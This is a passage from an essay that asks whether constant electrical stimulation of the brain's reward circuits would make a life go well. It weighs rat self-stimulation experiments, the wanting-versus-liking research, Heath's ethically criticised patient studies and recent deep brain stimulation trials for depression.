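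Changing goals are also a problem for the model. If the stimulation makes her stop caring about work and friends, her setpoints may shift to match her actual state. Her distance from them then falls from 5 to 0, and if that counts as reward, giving up her goals produces more reward than nearly achieving them does in the ordinary life. Desire theorists face the same problem with desires that the implant erases.

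De Font-Reaulx makes two other objections. One is that goals like proving a famous conjecture in mathematics work very differently in the mind from simple rewards like calories, so a single theory may not cover both. The other is that the theory leads to a regress. People have to acquire most of their goals, presumably by learning, but learning needs a target, which the goals were meant to provide. Juechems and Summerfield recognise that if we choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards goals, neither explains the other. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to more complex goals, and that some other goals come from friends and advertising, but they admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals. They also accept that liking alone explains some behaviour, such as taking an extra bite of dessert on a full stomach.

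### Whether there is one reward function to score

Every total so far depends on a person having a single scale of reward. Barto says in a footnote that one organism might contain many learning agents, each with its own reward signal.

There is good evidence for more than one way of learning what to do. Daw and O'Doherty (2013), in *Multiple Systems for Value Learning*, discuss several systems that control behaviour, and trace some errors and compulsions to how they interact. A habitual system repeats actions that were rewarded before. A goal-directed system uses a model of what leads to what to work out an action's likely result at the time of choice. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, review the evidence for this division and for a similar one in Pavlovian learning, where an animal learns to respond to a cue such as a bell.

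Barto describes an experiment that shows why a store of past rewards can't fully explain behavior. Hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested some of them when they were full, they ran more slowly straight away, before they could learn that food is less rewarding to a rat that has eaten.

The two systems could share a reward function, using the same signal and differing only in how they predict it. Butlin therefore says only that if the systems use different reward functions, people don't have a unique one. Butlin also takes seriously the possibility that reinforcement learning is a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case we may have no reward functions.

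Researchers disagree about whether brains store a value for each action or simply learn which action to take. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that even methods of the second kind involve value. This dispute matters little here, because a learner of either kind needs some feedback, and an electrode could supply it. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, raises a deeper doubt, arguing that identifying our values with either the rewards we represent or the future rewards we expect is incomplete. A total of the woman's rewards could then be perfectly accurate and still leave out some of what she values.

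Suppose, though, that she has two reward functions and the current acts on only one of them. The function her habits use gives the stimulated life an average reward of 7 and the ordinary life 2. The function her planning uses gives the stimulated life, which is sixty years of lying in bed, an average of 1 and the ordinary life 3. If the first function has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the stimulated life averages 1 + 6w and the ordinary life 3 − w. The stimulated life therefore has the higher average whenever w is more than about 0.29.

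Learning theory doesn't determine what w should be. Setting it by how much of her behaviour each system controls seems doubtful, even though her habits might control nearly all of it under constant stimulation. A gambler's habits can control most of his evenings, and we don't usually conclude from this that the evenings are going well for him.

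## Whether stimulating reward circuits feels good

The hedonist argument for the stimulated life assumes that the current gives the woman with the implant intense pleasure for sixty years. Her eagerness to keep it on would be weak support for that assumption if people and animals can be eager for things they don't enjoy. A gambler, for example, may be unable to leave a machine he no longer enjoys, and she might be in the same position. Most of the evidence comes from rats, and the rest comes from a small number of patients who can describe how the current feels.

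### What rats will do for the current

James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain, according to *James Olds*, a biographical memoir (Thompson, 1999). He had recently arrived at McGill University and was aiming electrodes at a part of the midbrain involved in sleep and arousal, but one missed. The rat with that electrode kept returning to the corner of the box where Olds had given it a brief current. By the second day, he could steer the rat almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction with current. He then withheld its food for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze, with mash in both arms and the current available halfway along the right one. Every time, the rat ran to the halfway point and stopped there without going on to the food.

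In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats electrically stimulate sites in their own brains by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and was then switched off for thirty minutes. Olds and Milner measured the share of thirty-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed a site as rewarding if that share was higher while the lever worked, and as punishing if it was lower. Stimulating many of the sites made no difference. Stimulating the septal area, near the middle of the brain, had the strongest rewarding effect.

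The first rat that could stimulate its own brain by pressing a lever did so about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Later rats pressed much faster, and *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how the rate varied with electrode position.

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
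|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | about 5 or fewer |
| Anterior forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Olds made rats run a maze to reach the pedal, to test whether they were seeking the current or only pressing out of some sort of compulsion when shut in a small box. Their first run of the first day took more than 100 seconds on average, and their first run of the fourth day took 12. They hadn't yet had any current on the fourth day, so they must have remembered where to find it.

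To measure how much the rats wanted the current, Olds put a lever at each end of a box, with an electrified grid between them. Each lever gave three bursts of current, after which the rat had to cross the grid to get three more. He increased the shock from the grid until the rat refused to cross. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did for food. Shizgal adds in *On the neural computation of utility* that rats will give up their only chance to eat that day for the current, and will choose it over water after a long time without drinking.

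These experiments also bear on Ng's expectation that no natural limit would dull this pleasure. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to pressing at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had only one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when the lever was always available. So whether a rat tires of the current depends on where the electrode is. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, suggest that brain stimulation may be one of very few rewards that never satisfy, which fits the hypothalamic rats better than the septal ones.

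The rates in the table don't reliably measure how pleasant stimulation was at each site. Olds thought the top rate at a site probably depended on how many reward cells lay around the electrode's tip. People can also do one thing faster than another without enjoying it more, as when they shell pistachios faster than they sip good whisky.

### What the signal leaves out

Peter Shizgal, a neuroscientist at Concordia University, has studied what signal the current produces. He starts from the finding that, if each burst of current lasts the same time, its rewarding effect seems to depend only on the total number of times the stimulated cells fire. A hundred cells firing ten times each have the same effect as twenty cells firing fifty times each, because both make 1,000 firings. Shizgal calls this the counter model. It explains how an electrode can produce reward even though it makes all the cells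 fire at once, which probably never happens naturally. A circuit that responds only to the total number of firings would respond to the stimulation as it does to any other reward.

Shizgal says that when an animal finds food, its brain has to identify and locate it, estimate when or how often more will come, and judge how good it is given how hungry the animal is. He thinks separate processes do these jobs in parallel. The current drives the process that judges how good something is, and the brain can also track the current's timing, but the perceptual process that identifies and locates food gets no usable information. The rat learns that the lever brings something valuable, how intense it is and how soon it comes, but not what it is.

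None of this requires the rat to feel anything. Shizgal holds that the signal can guide action without awareness, although people may experience it as pleasure when they attend to it. If the woman with the implant experiences it that way, she might feel that something is marvellous without knowing what. Truth-adjusted hedonism discounts a pleasure when its object isn't real, but it might not discount hers, because her pleasure might have no object for her to be mistaken about.

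Shizgal describes a rat that receives some current in the start box of a runway and expects more at the far end. It sniffs around, tries to jump over the barrier, and sprints as soon as the barrier drops. The experimenter then turns off the current at the far end. Within a few trials the rat stays in the start box and yawns, although the current there hasn't changed. Its earlier excitement evidently depended on what it expected to get next. We can't tell whether it enjoyed the current in the start box, because a contented rat would also have had no reason to run.

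### Wanting and liking

Shizgal's account does not tie reward closely to pleasure, and Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent decades trying to separate the two. Yvain's online essay *Are wireheads happy?* gives an everyday example. After eating one Pringle, Yvain is much more motivated to eat a second, but the Pringles taste no better than before.

Berridge measured enjoyment in animals by their facial reactions rather than by how hard they worked for something. Babies lick their lips when given something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when given something bitter. Rats make similar movements. An experimenter can put a drop of sugar solution straight into a rat's mouth and count these reactions, even if the rat would never have gone to fetch the sugar.

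*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when sugar was put in their mouths, just as other rats do. Berridge had expected the lip-licking to stop because, like most of his colleagues in the 1980s, he believed that dopamine produced pleasure. The lip-licking wasn't a fixed reflex to sugar, since the rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and then gaped at it.

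Berridge and his colleagues also used electrodes to stimulate the dopamine system in rats. Berridge (2018) reports in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that the rats became intensely eager to eat but showed no more sign of liking the food. He concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, and that the pleasure of having them has a different source. He puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a brain process that can occur without conscious desire.

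If that is right, the woman might want each burst of current badly and get little or no pleasure from it. Berridge points out that reward electrodes often set off other desires as well. Rats given free stimulation would suddenly start to eat, drink or mate. When doctors first switched on an electrode in one German patient, he said that he was in Cologne, had never seen the cathedral, and planned to visit it soon.

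The electrode experiment is weaker evidence about the stimulated life than it seems. It tested whether the current made food more pleasant, not whether the current itself was pleasant. The rats could have enjoyed the stimulation enormously without liking their food any better, as someone newly in love may find that her soup tastes the same as before. Counting lip movements wouldn't have revealed that enjoyment. Nor can it show that a rat feels anything when it licks its lips, since Berridge allows that "liking", too, can be unconscious.

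There is also some doubt about whether reward electrodes act mainly through dopamine. They often target the medial forebrain bundle, a group of nerve fibres running through the hypothalamus. Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022), in *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, explain that short pulses of current mostly excite fast, insulated fibres in this bundle that don't release dopamine. They infer that these fibres and dopamine cells contribute to reward-seeking by separate routes, whereas the usual view was that the fibres activate the dopamine cells. They draw this inference because rats will also work for flashes of light that activate dopamine cells directly, and a drug that prolongs dopamine's effects changed the rats' pursuit of the light and of the current in different ways. If Pallikaras and Shizgal are right, we could know that dopamine never causes pleasure and still not know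 how the stimulation feels.

### Where stimulation does increase liking

Berridge has found places in the brain, which he calls hedonic hotspots, where stimulation makes rats enjoy sugar more. Each is about a cubic millimetre in a rat and, scaled by brain size, would be about a cubic centimetre in a person. Tiny injections of opioids and some related chemicals into a hotspot double or triple the rats' liking reactions. Dopamine doesn't have this effect, and the same opioids injected just outside the hotspot often make the rats want food more without liking it more. In rats whose neurons respond to light, using light to stimulate a hotspot in the orbitofrontal cortex or the insula roughly doubled their liking reactions to sugar.

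A surgeon who wanted to make the hedonist's assumption true might therefore do better to aim at the hotspots than at the dopamine system. This would be difficult because the hotspots work as a network. If an experimenter suppresses one while stimulating another, the extra liking disappears, so a single wire might not be enough.

The rats also had sugar in their mouths, so the experiments show that a hotspot can magnify an existing pleasure, but not that it can create one. If human hotspots only amplify pleasure, the woman would need things to enjoy, such as food, music or company. Her life would then be closer to the richer life that Pearce hopes for than to sixty years in bed.

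### Dopamine and enjoyment in people

People can rate how much they want something separately from how much they like it. Berridge cites studies in which drugs that block dopamine, or diets that reduce its release, made people want food, cocaine or heroin less but didn't change how much they said they liked them. L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine, didn't increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge add that patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they feel too apathetic to get one.

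Experimenters offered people who used cocaine two buttons, one for a very low dose of the drug and one for salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that neither delivered any cocaine. They pressed the cocaine button more, though they believed they had pressed the two about equally. So a person can work for a drug without feeling its effects or noticing that they prefer it.

The best evidence that dopamine does contribute to pleasure comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people L-DOPA (which the body converts to dopamine), the dopamine blocker risperidone, and a placebo in separate sessions. The participants rated their pleasure as they listened to songs and could spend their own money on the recordings. L-DOPA increased both their pleasure and what they were willing to pay, and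 risperidone reduced both. Risperidone also affects serotonin, so its effects alone would be weak evidence about dopamine, but L-DOPA's opposite effects support the dopamine explanation.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that dopamine has nothing to do with pleasure. Music may be a special case because so much of its pleasure depends on waiting for the next phrase. In *Anatomically distinct dopamine release during anticipation and experience of peak emotion to music* (2011), Salimpoor, Benovoy and colleagues scanned people whose favourite pieces gave them chills. One region released dopamine mainly as the best moment approached and another when it arrived. If dopamine adds to enjoyment by sharpening anticipation, it would do little for a woman whose current never changes, because she has nothing to look forward to. That is only a guess, and the music experiments do show that wanting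 and liking are less cleanly separated in people than studies of lip-licking in rats would suggest.

### How the pressing could grow by itself

Wanting can also increase with practice when pleasure doesn't. This could happen if the current supplies a fixed prediction error instead of a reward, since the learned value then never levels off. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1 from each press, the lever's value after *n* presses is

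V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If the current fixes the error at 1 instead, the value is

V = 0.1n

| Presses | Value if the current supplies a reward of 1 | Value if the current supplies an error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

If a meal has a value of 3, an animal that gets a reward from each press will always leave the lever to eat, but one that gets a fixed error from each press will stop leaving after about thirty presses. The calculation doesn't include pleasure, and the second animal would stay at the lever even if pressing it had never brought any reward.

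The neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs work in roughly this way. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a computational process gone awry*, represents the surge of dopamine that a drug causes as D and changes the prediction error to

error = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

The "max" in Redish's rule keeps the error from falling below D, so the value rises with every dose. If D is 1 and the drug brings no other reward, the long expression comes to 1 − V(s), which on its own would make the value level off at 1, as it would with an ordinary reward.

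Redish's model can be tested using an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food and an experimenter adds a light, the animal learns very little about the light, because the food comes as no surprise. On Redish's rule a drug always produces a positive error, so an animal should learn about the light even if the tone already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, found that blocking did occur in rats given cocaine. Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, taught rats to press two levers for a large dose and then cut the dose on one of them. The rats came to like that lever less, as they would if they were correcting an expectation that was too high. Nicotine may be different, because Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The absence of blocking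 in nicotine high-responders*, found no blocking in the rats that reacted to it most strongly.

Those experiments used drugs, and a device that acts directly on neurons might come closer to producing a pure prediction error. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested rats in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. They set up blocking with sugar, so that the rats would normally ignore a new cue. When they used light to activate the rats' dopamine cells as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the cue. So artificial dopamine activity can act as a prediction error, although this doesn't show that value would keep rising forever.

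Olds's first lever-pressing rat gives a rough reason to doubt that each stimulation supplies a fixed prediction error. At one press every five seconds, the rat had pressed about 360 times when the current stopped. If each press supplied an error of 1 and added a tenth of it to the lever's value, that value would have reached 36. Without the current, each press removes a tenth of the remaining value. If the rat gives up when the value drops below 0.5, it should press 41 more times starting from 36, but only 7 more starting from 1. It pressed about seven times and then went to sleep. The threshold is invented, so the exact match means nothing, and the rat may just have noticed that the lever no longer worked. Still, a rat that valued the lever at 36 ought to have kept pressing for longer.

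Compulsion could arise even if Redish's model is wrong. Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more strongly, sometimes for years, especially to things they associate with the drug. These people then want the drug more, whether or not they like it more than before. Robinson and Berridge think this can also happen without drugs. An electrode that stimulated the same systems day after day might plausibly have a similar effect, and if it did, the woman's pleas to leave the current on would be poor evidence that she was enjoying it.

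### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes deep in the brains of psychiatric and neurological patients and let some of them control the current. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), his report on two of these patients, concludes that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

The first man had narcolepsy and preferred the button for the septal region. He said it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He never reached one, and he said he kept pressing, sometimes frantically, to try to get there. The other man had epilepsy and most often pressed the button for a site in the thalamus. It made him irritable. He felt he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to bring it into focus.

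Both men had understandable reasons for pressing. But a rat that pressed for either reason would look much like a rat feeling intense pleasure, and an experimenter would classify both brain sites as rewarding. The case of the man with epilepsy makes it especially hard to infer pleasure from pressing, because he pressed other, more pleasant buttons less often.

Heath's most notorious patient, known as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man who had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report that he pressed the button more than a thousand times in a session, seemed overwhelmed with euphoria, and protested when they disconnected him. Heath wanted to find out whether pleasurable stimulation would make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a prostitute. Mind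 Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* calls the study one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of "gay conversion therapy". It also describes the man as consenting, but a suicidal patient was in a poor position to refuse a doctor he depended on for treatment.

Another experiment by Heath's group had no such defence. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, discuss a 1963 paper on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The experimenters gave him a lever and a button and varied what each one did, to see whether he would behave like the animals in earlier studies. The 1963 paper calls him "clearly nonnormal" and does not mention whether he agreed to take part or understood what was happening.

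These failings wronged the patients, whatever the experiments found. They also make the findings less reliable. B-19 depended on the people who wrote the account of his euphoria, and they hoped he would find the stimulation pleasurable. He may well have felt euphoria, but he had a strong reason to tell them what they wanted to hear, and no one without a stake in the result was there to ask him about it.

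### The woman who wore out her finger

The patient who most resembles the woman in the stimulated life had an electrode implanted to treat pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus and a dial that set the strength of the current. Soon after the operation, she found that the stimulation also gave her erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the current on at three-quarters of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength. She became aroused but didn't reach orgasm.

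At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. The finger she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She tampered with the device to get more current and kept using it despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and partly numb. Over two years she also developed anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, and became almost completely inactive. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

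Her case suggests that her pressing wasn't a good guide to how much pleasure she was getting. It doesn't show that people press without any pleasure, because, unlike Heath's patient with epilepsy, she reported that the sensations were pleasurable. But the pleasure always fell short of what it seemed to be leading to, and she felt anxious along with it. A hedonist would have to subtract that anxiety, and the distress of begging for help, from whatever pleasure the current gave her. On the scale from −10 to 10, there is no obvious reason to put her at 7 rather than at 2 or below zero.

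A defender of the stimulated life can fairly set aside her ulcer and heartbeat problems, because she had no nurses and her implant had side effects. Her craving for more is harder to set aside, because it may be part of what this kind of stimulation does.

One patient, or even four, is weak evidence for a general conclusion. All of these patients were ill before they received electrodes, and the electrodes were in different positions. Berridge also argues that people are often poor at describing their own emotions and sometimes invent explanations for what they do. The man who kept pressing to recover a lost memory may have invented that reason for an urge he couldn't otherwise explain. Still, one good case can settle some questions. If one person presses constantly at a site that irritates him, then constant pressing doesn't guarantee pleasure. Similarly, a single sincere report that a current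 feels wonderful makes it hard to insist that no current ever could.

### Reports of bliss and joy

Koivuniemi and Otto quote an account of a man with epilepsy whom José Delgado and his colleagues stimulated in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. He was normally reserved and worried about his illness. Within thirty seconds of the stimulation he became talkative and friendly, and he then told jokes and sang flamenco loudly. His high spirits lasted about ten minutes. This happened in three sessions, but not when the doctors stimulated other areas. He wasn't pressing a button, so his behaviour can't be explained as a craving for more current. Koivuniemi and Otto complain, however, that there is no record that he wanted anyone to change his mood.

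More recent reports come from surgeons who stimulate the brain to plan operations for epilepsy. *Induction of a sense of bliss by electrical stimulation of the anterior insula* (Picard, Scavarda and Bartolomei, 2013) describes a young woman who felt a very pleasant floating sensation when that region was stimulated. Her seizures also began with moments of ecstasy, so her brain may have been unusually ready to produce such a feeling. The insula contains one of the hotspots that Berridge's group found in rats, but it is a large region and the sites may not correspond.

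In *Cingulum stimulation enhances positive affect and anxiolysis to facilitate awake craniotomy*, Bijanki, Manns and colleagues (2019) stimulated the cingulum bundle, a tract of fibres beneath the inner surface of the brain. Their first patient smiled, laughed and said she felt happy and relaxed. They later used the stimulation to keep her calm during awake brain surgery. Two other patients also smiled when stimulated, and their moods improved.

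These patients make it hard to argue that direct stimulation produces only craving. They also felt good when stimulated at sites other than those rats pressed fastest for, which fits the idea that pleasure and the drive to press depend on partly different circuits. But these reports describe cheerfulness during brain surgery, and none shows whether the feeling would last even a month, let alone whether a person could be held at 7 for sixty years.

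## How patients live with long-term stimulation

Many people already live with deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon places thin wires in a chosen region of the brain and connects them to a battery-powered stimulator, usually in the chest. Schermer (2011), in *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement*, reported that more than 35,000 patients had received it for Parkinson's disease, tremor and similar conditions. Its use for depression is still experimental, but depressed patients make the best comparison with the woman in the stimulated life because their doctors are trying to change how they feel. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike her, these patients are severely ill.

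### Where the wire goes and what patients notice

Researchers have tried stimulating at least eleven brain targets to treat depression. The three most relevant here are the subcallosal cingulate, the medial forebrain bundle and the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens.

The neurologist Helen Mayberg chose to stimulate the subcallosal cingulate, a small area behind the eyes, because it seemed overactive in depressed people and became less active when a treatment worked. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes Mayberg's first operation, on a former nurse in May 2003. Current at the lowest contact on the wire had no effect. When the team switched to the next contact, half a millimetre higher, the patient asked whether they had just done something. She suddenly felt very calm, and compared the feeling to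 seeing the first shoots after a long winter. It disappeared as soon as the current stopped.

One later patient felt as if a cloud of dust had cleared, and another saw more colour in the room. Patients who had such a moment had a good chance of improving over the next few months, but the lasting improvement came gradually and had nothing to do with euphoria. A woman who had once had a drinking problem went home and waited for the electrodes to make her feel drunk, and Mayberg had to tell her that this would not happen.

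Mayberg says she brings patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. Her figures fit the scale on which the hedonist put the stimulated woman at 7. If treatment lifts someone from −8 to 0 for twenty years, she gains 160 points, more than the ordinary life's total of 120, without ever feeling better than neutral. A hedonist can therefore explain why the treatment is worth so much, but the patient's life hardly resembles the stimulated woman's.

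Rats work especially hard for current in the medial forebrain bundle, so it seems a better place to find bliss. Thomas Schlaepfer, a psychiatrist who treated patients at this site with the surgeon Volker Coenen in Bonn, told Frank that he had never seen them develop hypomania, an abnormally high, restless mood short of full mania. When he set the current too high, the patients' worst reaction was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

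In *Dopamine and Beyond*, Pallikaras and Shizgal (2022) call a rat working for rewarding brain stimulation a mirror image of depression. The rat is energetic and expects good things, while a depressed person lacks the energy to pursue what she used to enjoy and expects little from it. Yet, as Pallikaras and Shizgal noted in their earlier article on reward circuits, depressed patients rate sugar solutions about as highly as other people do. If this holds for other pleasures, the patients mainly lack the drive to pursue them, and stimulation may restore that drive without being especially pleasant itself.

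Two other findings support this idea. In one study, behavioural activation, a therapy that gets depressed people to do more rewarding things, worked as well as the full course of cognitive behavioural therapy it came from. A quick boost to the reward system, however, evidently isn't the same as recovery. Stimulant drugs raise dopamine and lift mood quickly, but the lift fades, and a company abandoned plans to market one of them as an add-on treatment for depression after two large trials failed.

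Mayberg distrusts stimulation of the reward system because she thinks patients will end up demanding more and more current. The woman who wore a sore into her finger on the dial of her stimulator fits that prediction, but Schlaepfer's patients don't. However, the woman controlled her own current, and the rats got a burst for each press. A patient who gets a steady current whatever she does has no reason to press anything, so the absence of compulsive pressing in Schlaepfer's patients is weaker evidence against Mayberg's prediction than it might seem.

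### How well the treatment works

A depressed person may improve after brain surgery because of the stimulation, but also because she was hopeful, because a devoted team was looking after her, or because her illness was easing anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers can give every participant an implant but stimulate only some of them. According to Pallikaras and Shizgal, long randomised trials of this kind have not yet shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation, at the medial forebrain bundle or elsewhere. Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026) describes a larger trial now under way, the TRANSCEND study, in which about 100 participants have implants and researchers have switched on only half of the devices.

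The failed trials make it risky to conclude from happy patients that stimulation works. But a treatment that helps some people a great deal can still fail on average if the electrode is in the wrong place for the others, so the trials don't prove that stimulation has no effect. Several teams now choose the site and settings separately for each patient.

The best-known recent case is that of a 44-year-old man who had been severely depressed for over thirty years. According to the University of Minnesota, he had tried more than twenty medications and three courses of electroconvulsive therapy, and had nearly died in two suicide attempts. *Personalized Adaptive Cortical Electro-stimulation (PACE) in Treatment-Resistant Depression*, a 2025 preprint, describes how researchers mapped his brain networks with a scanner and placed electrodes on the surface of his brain. One network, which helps pick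 out what deserves attention, covered far more of his cortex than is normal.

A man who had been ill for thirty years cried when the team switched on his brain stimulator. In Gizmodo's *Man Experiences Joy For the First Time in Decades After Brain Stimulation*, the psychiatrist Ziad Nahas recalls that the man said, "I'm not sad, I'm just happy", and didn't know what to do with the emotion. The team adjusted his settings at home over weeks and months, and he is now in remission. Coincidence seems unlikely after such a long illness, but a single patient can't show how often the method would work. His electrodes also weren't in the reward circuits that the rats worked to stimulate, so his joy is weak evidence about how stimulating those circuits would feel.

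A team at Zhejiang University announced results from six patients in November 2026. Its system, DeepAxtiv, selects a target for each patient and adjusts the stimulation using signals from the brain. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six responded and five went into remission, within one to eight weeks. The team compares this with international averages of 54 per cent responding and 41 per cent in remission, usually after a year or two.

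If each patient had a 54 per cent chance of responding, all six would respond only about one time in forty (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025), so luck alone is a poor explanation. But the team had no control group and has published no paper, and the result could depend heavily on which patients it chose and how hopeful they were. The symptoms of one patient, a 30-year-old woman, changed markedly when the current was turned off and eased when it was turned back on. This is better evidence, although there is no sign that she was kept from knowing when the device was on.

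Faisal (2026), in *China's DeepAxtiv Brain Implant Reports 100% Response in Early Depression Trial*, explains that a patient counts as responding if her score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, falls by more than half, and as in remission if it is seven or below. The scale counts symptoms, so the best possible score is zero, and a patient who is merely content could score as well as one who is overjoyed. Even a perfect result would not show whether any patient was near the stimulated woman's rating of 7.

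Some of these patients feel little when the current starts. Baylor College of Medicine describes a patient called John, who felt little emotion at first from some of the most promising patterns of stimulation. His doctors predicted that the benefit would come later, and he improved steadily over the following weeks. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Highly Individualized Deep-Brain Stimulation Helps a Patient With Severe Treatment-Resistant Depression* describes a 36-year-old woman whose device delivered current only at particular moments of the day. If she felt well between those moments, her good mood can't have been only the feeling of the current.

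### Stimulation through the scalp

In November 2026, Feixue Wang and colleagues published a trial of brain stimulation that needed no surgery. They used electrodes on the scalp to deliver two rapid currents at slightly different frequencies, for example 1,000 and 1,010 cycles a second. Where the currents overlap, they drift in and out of step, so their combined strength rises and falls ten times a second, the difference between the two frequencies. This slow rhythm can affect cells deep in the brain that ordinary scalp stimulation doesn't reach. Wang's team aimed it at the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in judging what things are worth.

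Psychiatric News' *Reward-Targeting Neuromodulation Protocol Reduces Depressive Symptoms* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 76 healthy volunteers the 10-cycle rhythm, a 5-cycle rhythm or a sham, and had them play a learning game in which they could win or lose money. The 10-cycle group improved most at learning to win. The groups didn't differ significantly in learning to avoid losses.

The team then recruited 69 adults with mild depressive symptoms, who averaged 16 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. Global Times' *Chinese scientists develop non-invasive brain stimulation approach showing promise* (2026) reports that each had twenty minutes of stimulation a day for three days in a double-blind trial. A week later, scores in the 10-cycle group had fallen by 2.8 points more than in the sham group, while the 5-cycle group did no better than the sham group. The effect was small and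 the follow-up short, but unlike the more dramatic cases, the trial had a control group.

"Improved reward learning" means learning faster from rewards, not feeling more reward. Tu Yiheng, one of the researchers, says that a single session raised the learning rate by 10 per cent. In the earlier example of the mouse and the cheese, that would raise α from 0.5 to 0.55. The sound would then have a value of 0.55 instead of 0.5 after one trial, and 0.959 instead of 0.9375 after four. The mouse would learn the sound's value sooner, but it would get no extra cheese or reward.

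The implant in the stimulated life instead adds 6.5 to the reward at every step. Faster learning might still help a depressed person discover sooner that a walk with a friend is worth the effort, but only if she goes on the walk. The two results together do not show that people's moods improved because they learned better. The effect also depends on where the brain is stimulated and at what frequency. EPFL's *Hitting the target with non-invasive deep brain stimulation* reports that the same technique disrupted reward learning when applied to the striatum at 80 cycles a second.

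### The patient who asked to be happier

Stimulation can cause euphoria, though, and the clearest case involved the nucleus accumbens. A 33-year-old German man had electrodes there for obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and they had helped. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen about a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives these results.

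| Voltage | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | about normal | about normal |
| 4 | 10 | none |
| 5 | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

The man's response is better evidence for the hedonist than any rat's lever-pressing, because he grinned and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. But he felt it for minutes, not years, and one more volt brought his anxiety almost back to where it had started. That is evidence against the hope of making a person happier just by turning up the current.

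The man and Synofzik settled on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked for more, because he wanted to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that living in permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that people need room for their moods to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. The man gave in. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

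Synofzik and two colleagues defended the decision in 2012. They argued that doctors don't have to go beyond an established therapeutic level because a patient wants it, just as patients don't set their own heart pacemakers. They didn't think using stimulation to make someone happier was necessarily unethical, but they saw no good evidence that it would benefit the patient. Stimulation was also expensive. The system cost $20,000, the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000, and the battery lasted three to five years. At that rate, the woman in the stimulated life would need twelve to twenty batteries.

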